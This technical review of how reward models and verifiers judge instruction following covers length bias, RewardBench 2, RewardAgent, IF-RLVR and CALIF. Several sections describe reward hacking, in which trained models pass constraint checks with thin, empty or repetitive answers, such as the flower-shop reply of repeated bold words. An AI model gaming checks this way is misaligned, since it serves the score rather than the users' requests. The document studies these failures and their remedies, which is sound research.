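Evaluators have tried to remove the preference for length from their scores. To compute its *length-controlled win rate*, AlpacaEval fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the lengths of the answers, then removes the length term and predicts the choices again. Suppose a model wins 62% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, 0.19 remains, and the corrected win rate is about 55%.

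The regression's length adjustment makes a general comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't account for what any user asked for. It is the same for a 120-word answer whether the user wanted at most 100 words, at most 150 or at least 500. The adjustment also changes gradually with length, so answers of 99 and 101 words get almost the same correction, although only the first meets a 100-word limit.

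Correcting for average length has the same weakness. One model might write 50 words when asked for 50 and 250 when asked for 250, while another writes 150 both times. Both average 150 words, but only the first follows the instructions. Comparing answers of equal length does not solve this either. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval that matches the lengths of the two answers. If the user asked for 100 words and both answers have 300, their lengths match but neither follows the instruction.

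Length-controlled win rates may not fully correct for length, even when the prompt sets no limit. Yuan and colleagues moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by telling it to write answers of different lengths. Part of that change could reflect a real difference in quality, since some requests deserve longer answers than others. They take it as a sign that developers can still manipulate the score through length.

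## RewardBench 2: can reward models tell that a constraint was broken?

A preference for long answers can explain why a reward model favors an answer that exceeds a word limit, but not why it would favor one that uses a banned letter. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, includes a more general test called Precise Instruction Following. Each of its 160 prompts combines a user's request with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", and comes with one answer that follows the constraint and three that break it. A reward model gets the item right if it gives the highest score to the answer that follows the constraint, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

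### Four answers from one writer

Malik and colleagues took the requests from unreleased chat logs, checked by hand that each constraint suited its request, and used verifiers to sort the answers. The hard part was keeping differences in quality out of the comparison. They write that it isn't clear in advance whether a poor answer that follows the constraint is better than a good answer that breaks it. If a weak model had written the answer that followed the constraint and a strong model had written the other three, a reward model's preference for a violation might be justified.

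So for each prompt, RewardBench 2 took all four answers from the same model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also avoids a bias found elsewhere in the study, that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. RewardBench 2 dropped the constraints that most damaged the writing, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

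The four answers can differ in quality even though they come from one writer. An answer without the letter u cannot contain "you", "but" or "because", so it will often be a little stiffer than the others. Some of the failures on this test may therefore be defensible judgments of quality. The test also has only 160 prompts, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

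### Scores in 2025 and since

In Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, the 17 trained reward models scored between 35.0% and 45.0% on constraints. LLM judges ranged from 33.1% for GPT-4o to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. About half of all the models scored above 90% on safety, which tests whether a model prefers an appropriate refusal to complying with a harmful request.

Larger reward models did no better on constraints. With the same training data, one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.9% and one built on the 8B version scored 44.4%. Whether the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions seemed to matter more. Reward models built on the base versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B both scored 36.2%, and those built on the instruction-trained versions both scored 44.4%.

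A month later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported a much higher score, 66.2%, for a trained reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. People checked an initial set of preference pairs with the help of search engines and LLMs, and LLMs were then used to extend it to 26 million pairs. The same data and method gave only 49.1% with Qwen3-8B.

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved LLM judges without retraining them. They had a strong LLM analyze a judge's attempts at 100 examples with known answers and draft several sets of judging instructions. They then kept the set that worked best on those examples. On the 60 remaining constraint prompts, the instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 45.0% to 76.1%.

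| Model | Type | Constraints | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Trained reward model | 37.2% | 95.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Trained reward model | 45.0% | 91.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained reward model | 49.1% | 94.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained reward model | 66.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 39.7% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 54.4% | 90.3% |
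| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 61.9% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LLM judge | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with instructions | LLM judge | 76.1% | 96.4% |

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *VERA* (October 2026), a paper on training LLM judges. An earlier preview of the model had scored 46.9% on constraints. The paper's own judges, trained from Qwen3-8B on general preference data, improved only from 30.8% to 35.0%. Its comparison models all date from 2024 or 2025, so its table doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

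### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-N selection. A small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, which included mathematics, code, factual questions and the constraints in IFEval. For each of 113 reward models, the team kept the answer it scored highest for each prompt and graded that answer. They chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of their 16 right that choosing among them made little difference.

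Across the 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on the seven test sets. The benchmark score correlated less strongly with IFEval results. IFEval results also correlated less strongly with results on the other test sets, which suggests that picking out answers that obey constraints is partly a separate skill.

A high average is therefore not enough when constraints matter. QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 76.7% on RewardBench 2, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 75.4%, but scores 17 points lower on constraints. A developer who wants constraints enforced would do better to look at the constraint score, and better still to test candidate models on the constraints that users write.

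Benchmark scores were a poorer guide to training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9%, was built on Llama 8B Instruct, and training with it raised the average only to 54.5. Another, built on the Tulu model itself, had a benchmark score of 49.8% but raised the average to 60.2. In best-of-16 selection, the Llama-based reward model did better, with a result of 56.4 against 48.0 for the Tulu-based one. A reward model can therefore be good at choosing among finished answers and still be a bad match for the model being trained.

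### RewardAgent: adding a program to the score

If a reward model handles constraints badly, a developer can leave that part of the job to a program. But users can write any constraint they like, so nobody can prepare all the programs in advance. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that writes them as needed. It works as follows:

1. An LLM reads the prompt and decides whether the answer needs a constraint check, a factual check, both or neither.
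2. For a constraint check, an LLM lists the checkable constraints and writes a short Python function for each. If a function crashes, the LLM gets the error message and tries again.
3. Each function returns 1 if the answer obeys its constraint and 0 if not, and the system averages the results.
4. The system adds this average, and any result from the factual check, to the score from an ordinary reward model called ArmoRM.

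Every term in the sum has a weight of 1, so the result depends on the scale of the reward scores. In the sky example, answer A would get 9 + 0 = 9 and answer C would get 7 + 1 = 8, so A would still win despite using the banned word. If the same reward model gave scores of 0.9 and 0.7, C would win by 1.7 to 0.9. Averaging also weakens each constraint when there are several, so an answer that breaks one of four loses only 0.25 points.

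To test the system, Peng and colleagues built IFBench, a set of 444 items that shares its name with a separate benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues. GPT-4o added three to five constraints to each of several hundred short instructions, then wrote eight answers to each. Every item pairs an answer that satisfies all the constraints with one that breaks at least one, so random guessing would be right half the time. Some constraints concern style or content, which a Python function cannot easily check.

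| Constraints broken by the worse answer | Items | ArmoRM alone | RewardAgent (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 264 | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Two | 133 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Three or more | 47 | 72.3% | 78.7% |
| All items | 444 | 62.8% | 75.5% |

ArmoRM did worst when the answers differed by a single violation, and nearly all of RewardAgent's improvement came from those items. When the answer broke two constraints, the gain was only four items out of 133. Part of the remaining error occurred because the LLM did not always call for a constraint check in the first step. Calling for the check on every item raised accuracy to 77.5%.

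Peng and colleagues then used RewardAgent to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each IFEval prompt, and it chose better answers than ArmoRM alone. This is not surprising, since IFEval grades answers with programs much like the ones RewardAgent writes.

The training results are more informative because they include a measure of general quality. The researchers had a 7B model write eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with pairs chosen by ArmoRM, and to 58.2% with pairs chosen by a RewardAgent that used small open models. An LLM judge rated the model's general answers 6.0 out of 10 with ArmoRM and 6.1 with RewardAgent, so the improvement in following constraints came with no sign of a loss in quality.

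The advantage nearly disappeared when the pairs came from an existing collection of other models' answers. The IFEval scores were then 58.6% and 59.4%, and the quality ratings were 6.0 and 5.8.

### When the constraint is a style

The reward model alone has to check a constraint on style, such as a casual tone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust their scores when a prompt calls for a particular style. For each of 1,097 questions, LLMs wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. An LLM then wrote four prompts, each designed to make a different answer the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse and highly formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual and wordy answer.

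The lowest scores can be compared with what a reward model would get if it ignored the requested style. Such a model would rank the answers the same way for every prompt. Because each answer is right for exactly one of the four prompts, the model would be right 25% of the time. In comparisons of two answers, it would be right half the time.

The best of 24 reward models and LLM judges picked the right answer 49.3% of the time, and the best result on pairs was 70.0%. Reward models evidently respond to a requested style, but they often still score a generally favored answer higher. Some of their errors may be reasonable choices, because LLMs wrote both the prompts and the answers and people checked only a fifth of the items.

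The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was better than the Qwen3-8B version at judging checkable constraints, but not style. It scored 17 points higher on the constraint prompts in RewardBench 2 and slightly lower on the four-answer test of style, 46.6% against 49.2%.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing the preference. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the four answers the same way under all three wordings in 58.0% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model asked to rank the answers directly, did so in only 16.3%, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

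### Missed or outweighed?

A low score on the constraint test could mean either that the reward model misses violations or that it detects them but deducts too little.

A reward model that misses most violations can be about as accurate as one that detects them all but penalizes them too little. A model that detects the violations in 20% of the prompts and picks at random among the four answers in the rest would get 20% + 80%/4 = 40% right. Suppose another model detects every violation, but its scores also vary for other reasons, such as clarity or tone, and it deducts only half a standard deviation of that variation for a violation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the answer that obeys the constraint gets the highest score about 39% of the time. Deducting a full standard deviation would raise this to about 55%, roughly the score of the best LLM judges in 2025.

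The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that strong judges often give the constraint too little weight. The instructions raised its accuracy by 31 points without changing the model, so it must already have been able to get those items right. Without guidance, a judge has to decide for itself whether obedience or quality comes first, which Malik and colleagues themselves found unclear. But the instructions may also have made the judge check the text more carefully, which would explain part of the gain. Yue and colleagues saw a smaller gain with Qwen3-8B, from 30.0% to 42.8%. Smaller models may miss more violations, or they may just be worse at following the judging instructions.

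Peng and colleagues' results point more toward missed violations. When GPT-4o mini compared the answers in their test directly, it chose the one that followed the constraint only about 56% of the time. Programs written by the same model, combined with ArmoRM, reached 75.5%. When the researchers replaced the programs with GPT-4o mini's rating of each answer, accuracy fell to 60.4%. Word counts and single letters are much easier to check with code than by reading. Still, GPT-4o mini was rating the whole answer, so it may have detected some violations but given them little weight.

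The two versions of *Skywork-Reward-V2* also suggest that weight is not the only problem. Both learned from the same preference pairs, labeled by people and LLMs, so the labelers' strictness about constraints can't explain the gap between 66.2% and 49.1%. The gap must come from the underlying models, which plausibly differ in how well they detect violations.

A more direct test would score the same two answers with and without the constraint in the prompt. Suppose A, the sky answer containing "light", leads C by 2.1 points without the ban and by 2 points with it. The ban has made almost no difference, so the reward model has probably missed the violation, and the developer needs a program to find it. If A's lead instead shrinks from 5 points to 2, the reward model has detected the violation, but its 3-point deduction is too small. Training pairs like the reversed ones that Yuan and colleagues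 used for word limits could increase the deduction.

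## IFBench: training on the constraint alone, then adding the reward model back

RewardAgent adds programs that check constraints to a reward model. In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues instead began by training models with such programs, called verifiers, as the only reward. This made the models follow constraints far more often but answer requests less well, so the researchers then added a reward model to recover the lost quality.

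### Constraints that models had not practiced

By 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues thought these scores overstated the models' ability, because developers often trained on constraints built from IFEval's own 25 templates. They therefore wrote 58 new constraints for a benchmark called IFBench (not the set of the same name by Peng and colleagues). Some are ordinary, such as keeping the answer within a range of word counts. Many are much harder:

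- Use only words whose length is a prime number.
- Make each sentence longer than the previous one by a fixed number of words.
- Write two statements for every question.
- Start each sentence with the last word of the sentence before.

Most of the 300 test prompts attach such constraints to requests from real chat logs, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Ai2 (2026), which built the benchmark, reports that by May 2026 xAI's Grok 4.20 had the top score, 82.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

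Three of the 58 constraints prevent the model from answering the request. One requires the model to repeat the request with a different first word and not answer it. A model that obeys these constraints will look unhelpful, which matters when interpreting quality ratings.

### A reward that ignores the request

Pyatkin and colleagues call their training method IF-RLVR, for instruction following with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They wrote 29 more constraints for training, separate from the test constraints, and combined them with IFEval's. Training works as follows:

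1. A program takes an instruction from a public dataset and attaches up to five or six constraints at random, avoiding contradictory combinations.
2. The model writes 16 answers to the resulting prompt.
3. A verifier checks each constraint. The answer's reward is the sum of the results, each multiplied by a weight.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 rewards and makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

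If each constraint is worth 1 point, an answer that satisfies three of four constraints earns 3 points, regardless of how well it meets the request.

GRPO uses only the differences within a group of answers. It computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the documentation for the training code, shows that a reward of 10 among four zeros gives an answer the same advantage as a reward of 1 would. If every answer in the group has the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

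The main experiments started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model already trained on preference pairs. IF-RLVR raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The model had never trained on the IFBench constraints, so it had learned something more general than a list of templates. The largest gain, from 7.0 to 48.1, was on constraints about individual words, which also interfere most with what an answer can say.

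### Tiramisu and the flower shop

Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. An ordinary recipe lists its ingredients and names them again in the steps, and it repeats words like "the" and "add". Many models break the rule by writing something close to an ordinary recipe, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritize the rule.

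A tiramisu recipe can avoid repeating any word and still be usable, up to a point: "Whisk yolks with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso. Layer, chill overnight, dust cocoa." A cook could follow these 16 words, although they give no quantities. But the verifier would also give full credit to the single word "Tiramisu".

A ban on repetition favors short answers because each extra word might repeat an earlier one. If each word had a 2% chance of doing so, a 16-word recipe would pass about 72% of the time and a 100-word recipe about 13%. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the quantities, then the steps, from the recipe.

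Minimums encourage a different kind of bad answer. In an example of over-optimization from the same work, the request is a maths question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The prompt adds four constraints:

- Use the word "interview" at least five times.
- Write at least 972 words.
- Include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".
- Highlight at least six sections.

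The model's answer is just the five required words in bold, repeated over and over, with no maths. If each constraint is worth 1 point, this kind of answer can earn all 4 points, while a correct solution that met the other constraints but left out "shoulder" would earn 3.

A model could have met the constraints and avoided this failure by solving the problem in a few lines, then filling the remaining space with an imagined interview with the shopkeeper. But the prompt is odd, and randomly pairing instructions with constraints probably produced many like it. Training on such prompts may teach a model that constraints have little to do with the request.

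### The cost on ordinary requests

To measure the effect on quality, Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer responded to the prompt with its constraints removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, the original model's answers got higher ratings than the trained model's.

Part of that drop may be an unavoidable result of following the constraints. A judge that doesn't account for the constraint will rate a 16-word recipe poorly, and will give an even lower rating to a response that correctly repeats the request instead of answering it.

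This objection does not apply to AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts have no added constraints, and the model's score there also fell, from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores fell much less on tests with definite right answers, from 84.3 to 83.2 on grade-school maths and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model apparently kept most of its knowledge but wrote answers that the judge rated lower.

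Shorter answers could explain some of the AlpacaEval loss, since LLM judges often favor longer ones. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

Another of their models shows that IFBench measures little besides constraint following. They applied IF-RLVR to a Qwen2.5 7B base model, which then scored 53.7 on IFBench, ahead of GPT-4.1, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on grade-school maths. The low scores don't show that constraint training harmed the model, because it had not had the usual training for chat or maths tasks.

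### Adding the reward model back

The remedy was to adjust the verifier reward according to the score from a general reward model, trained for the Tülu 3 family. With V for the verifier reward and S for the reward score, the final reward F is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The table applies this to four invented answers to a prompt with one constraint. It also gives the advantage GRPO would compute if these four answers were the whole group.

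| Answer | S | V | Advantage from V alone | F | Advantage from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, obeys the constraint | 9 | 1 | +1.00 | 2 | +1.68 |
| Poor, obeys the constraint | 3 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Good, breaks the constraint | 9 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Poor, breaks the constraint | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.76 |

With the verifier alone, training encourages the poor compliant answer as strongly as the good one. With the combined reward, training favors the good compliant answer and makes the poor one slightly less probable. A good answer that violates the constraint gets no reward for its quality. RewardAgent instead adds the scores, so a high enough reward model score can make up for a violation.

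The combined reward also helps when every answer in a group satisfies the constraint. The verifier alone would give them all the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them, but the reward model can still separate good answers from poor ones.

The combined reward helps less when a constraint is hard. Suppose no answer in the group is both good and compliant, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with the verifier alone, and training again encourages poor answers that pass. If 5% of a model's answers are both good and compliant, at least one appears in about 56% of groups of 16 and about 34% of groups of 8. Pyatkin and colleagues used groups of 8 for the combined reward.

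The threshold of 7 is also crude. They chose it because it was close to the reward model's average score over a large set of answers, but some prompts may get low scores however good the answer is. In the sky example, answer B scores 8 and passes the whole-word check, so it would earn 2. Answer C scores exactly 7 and would earn 0.5, the same as "Because of the air."

The threshold limits the over-optimization that OpenAI saw in its summaries. An answer that scores 20 earns no more than one that scores 8, so a model gains nothing by continuing to push the reward score higher.

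### When there are several constraints

The rule keeps quality from outweighing compliance only when a prompt has a single constraint. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, each worth 1 point. An answer that meets four of them and scores above 7 earns 4 + 1 = 5, which is more than the 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 earned by an answer that meets all five but scores 7 or less.

This happens because crossing the threshold is worth 1.5 points, more than one constraint but less than two. A well-liked answer that met three of the five constraints would earn 4 points and lose to the disliked answer that met them all. With two constraints, a well-liked answer that meets one earns 2 points and beats a disliked answer that meets both, which earns 1.5.

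The assumption that each constraint is worth 1 point matters. Pyatkin and colleagues' formula is a sum with adjustable weights, but they don't give the weights' values. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write the same reward as an average over the constraints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes it as the fraction of constraints met, and scales its own rewards from 0 to 10. The table shows the effect the +1 and −0.5 adjustments would have on each scale.

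| Value of V when all five constraints are met | Meets four, well liked | Meets five, disliked | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (sum) | 5 | 4.5 | Meets four |
| 1 (average) | 1.8 | 0.5 | Meets four |
| 10 (scaled average) | 9 | 9.5 | Meets five |

If the constraint scores are averaged, a well-liked answer that met only one of the five constraints would receive a reward of 1.2, more than twice the reward for the disliked answer that met all five.

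Whether this is a fault depends on the user. Someone who asked for a recipe under five rules might well prefer a good recipe that misses one, while someone whose software will crash if the output has the wrong format would prefer a worse response in the right format. But the formula's scale determines this trade-off as a side effect, which a developer could easily overlook.

If both adjustments were halved, the well-liked answer would score 4.5 and the other 4.75, putting the constraints first again. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle with a different kind of bonus, partial credit for near misses such as an answer two words over its limit. The credit is always smaller than the value of one full constraint, so an answer that meets more constraints always earns more.

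*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by ranking the answers in a group by the verifier's result first, and using the preference score only to order answers with the same result. The advantages depend on rank, so the four answers in the earlier table would get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2 if the preference scores decided the order within each pair. On medical questions, this method averaged 65.2% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for GRPO without the preference score.

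That result may not carry over to constraints on text. A model that passes the check on a medical question has given the right answer, which is most of what the user wanted, but a model that passes a check for repeated words may have written only "Tiramisu". The ranking method gives the poor compliant answer an advantage of +0.67, whereas the combined reward gave it −0.15. Putting the constraint strictly first can therefore again reward poor answers that comply, which the reward model was meant to prevent.

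### How good is the balance?

Pyatkin and colleagues report these scores for the Tülu model:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

They conclude that combining the two rewards is a good way to balance the constraint against the request. The AlpacaEval 2 results strongly support this, since the combined reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost. But it kept only 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench (4.5 of 19.1 points). IFBench has 300 prompts, so 4.5 points is 13 or 14 prompts, and a score of 30 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The combined reward's gain on unfamiliar constraints could therefore be close to zero.

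This trade-off might still be worthwhile for a general chatbot, but the combined training achieved little for developers who need outputs to obey unusual rules.

The recovery on AlpacaEval 2 is also less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark's LLM judge and the reward model measure similar things. Training on one proxy for preference should improve the score on another, just as training on verifiers improves the score on IFEval.

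The two training runs also differed in more than the reward. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt, while the usual setup had about 2,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt. A shorter run with the verifier alone might also have lost less on AlpacaEval 2 and gained less on IFBench. A verifier-only run with 1,100 steps and 8 answers per prompt would settle this, but Pyatkin and colleagues don't report one.

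Another experiment in the same paper makes the missing comparison more important. To compare GRPO with DPO, the team trained the same starting model on a different set of about 32,000 prompts, again with verifiers as the only reward. GRPO reached 89.65 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench, almost the same as the combined run. Since a model can score near 30 without any reward model, the difference between 44.6 and 30 may be due as much to the training setup as to the reward.

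Yoon and colleagues later tried a similar rule on the same Tülu model. They replaced the reward model with an LLM judge and gave a bonus of 0.1 to answers that the judge rated above average. The model scored 28.1 on IFBench with one judge and 26.9 with a stronger one. With five constraints, an answer that met four could earn at most 0.9, while one that met all five would earn at least 1, so the bonus could not make up for a missed constraint. The reversed order therefore probably doesn't fully explain the combined run's low IFBench score.

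Other developers have used a judge to check something narrower than overall quality. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a check that the answer matches the intent of the instruction, along with trip wires that detect attempts to game the verifiers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) combines programs with an LLM judge in a single pass-or-fail reward, and its instruction-following training raised the IFBench score from 63.8 to 77.8. The judge checks conditions that no program can, such as whether an answer avoids recommending dishes with shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy earlier in the conversation. Adding a judge therefore need not prevent a large gain on IFBench. But a judge that checks only such conditions could still pass a thin answer, unless one of them is that the answer meets the request.

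## Frontier models that pass the check with thin answers

The strongest models also produce thin answers that pass a verifier. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues ran frontier models on IFBench, using its verifiers to measure constraint satisfaction. To measure response quality, they had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer met the request. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality.

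Every model in the comparison got high ratings when the prompts had no constraints. Adding constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that obeyed them most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got 2.00. An explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have passed the check.

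Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following using only IFBench's constraint scores, so a thin answer that passes the constraint check improves a model's result there.

A comparison between models doesn't show what caused the pattern, because their developers trained them in different ways.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Ai2 released versions of its open OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning, which allows a closer comparison. Yoon and colleagues tested three such pairs on IFBench. In all three, the later version satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well.

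The models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts have no added constraints.

| Model | IFBench before | IFBench after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B Think | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Think, 750 steps | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
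| 32B Think, 2,300 steps | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

The AlpacaEval 2 score fell for three of the four models and rose slightly for 7B Think. Scores on this benchmark typically vary by about 1.2 points between runs, so the changes in the 7B models are weak evidence. The 32B Think model is more informative because Ai2 continued the same training run. The additional steps raised its IFBench score by 20.5 points and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.1.

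The models also trained on maths, code and general chat, so the constraints may not have caused the whole decline. But when Ai2 trained a 7B model on IFEval constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. A model trained on the full mixture, which included chat answers scored by an LLM judge, reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high.

### The half of the goal that a verifier leaves out

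Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what goes wrong. Write x for the request, c for the constraint and y for an answer. A good model should produce answers that are probable given both the request and the constraint, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. Taking logarithms of the rest leaves two terms to maximize:

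log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer satisfies the constraint, which a verifier checks. The second measures how probable the answer would be if the user had made the same request without the constraint. A verifier reward leaves out the second term.

In the sky example, answers C and D both avoid the word "light", so the first term is equal for both. Suppose that, given the request alone, a model would write C once in 10,000 attempts and D ("Because of the air") once in 10 million. The second term then makes C 1,000 times as probable as D, while a verifier rewards them equally.

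The OLMo 3 pairs fit this explanation. Given the request alone, the versions from before reinforcement learning assigned lower probability to answers written after that training than to answers written before it.

But the second term is hard to use directly, because the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, and every extra token lowers it. A two-token reply averaging −6 per token totals −12, while a 200-token explanation averaging −1.25 totals −250, so the reply scores higher. An explanation can be written in vastly more ways than a two-token reply, so any particular explanation is improbable even if the model nearly always explains.

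Yoon and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. This average log-likelihood ranks the explanation first, but it is a practical substitute that does not follow from Bayes' rule, and it creates a new way to game the score.

### Why rewarding likelihood produced repetition

The simplest remedy would be to add a bonus that grows with the average log-likelihood. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, giving the bonus only to answers that satisfied at least one constraint. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%. But response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 from training with the verifier alone.

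The model had learned to repeat itself. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences in its answers that were distinct fell from 71% before training to 18% afterwards.

Repetition works because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens that average −1.5. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text averaging −0.05, the average for the whole answer rises to about −0.41 and its bonus roughly triples, though the answer is no more useful.

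### CALIF: a bonus with a floor and a ceiling

To prevent this, Yoon and colleagues reward an answer for being about as probable as a normal answer, and not for being as probable as possible. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), works as follows:

1. Before training, the reference policy writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
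2. A program computes the average log-likelihood of both answers given the request alone. The value for the constrained answer becomes the lower bound, and the value for the unconstrained answer becomes the upper bound.
3. During training, the program computes the same average for each new answer.
4. An answer below the lower bound gets only the verifier reward. An answer between the bounds gets the verifier reward plus 0.1, provided it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer above the upper bound gets zero, even if it satisfies every constraint.

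The lower bound reflects how well the model answered the request under the same constraints before training. The upper bound is based on the assumption that an answer under constraints should be no more predictable than an ordinary answer. Because the bounds come from sampled answers, the lower one is sometimes above the upper one. In that case there is no bonus, and only answers above the upper bound lose their verifier reward.

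The table shows the rewards for four invented answers to a prompt with one constraint, using bounds of −1.5 and −0.8. It also shows the advantage that GRPO, the training algorithm, would compute if these four answers were the whole group.

| Answer | Average log-likelihood | Verifier reward | CALIF reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, obeys | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| One word, obeys | −5.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
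| Repetitive, obeys | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Good, disobeys | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

In this group, training still strongly encourages the one-word answer. The bonus matters much more when every answer obeys the constraint. If two answers earn 1.1 and two earn 1, the advantages are +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages. This may explain why CALIF preserved quality with every bonus tested, from 0.001 to 1.

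Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with verifier-only training in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. These are the average results on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of quality:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

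CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred CALIF's answer in 1,065 cases and the verifier-trained model's in 222, with 213 ties.

Both bounds were necessary. Without the lower bound, Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank to 106 tokens on average and their quality fell to 2.16. Without the upper bound, they grew to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51. The bounds did not need to be precise, since estimating them from eight answers of each kind and making the range slightly narrower or wider changed little.

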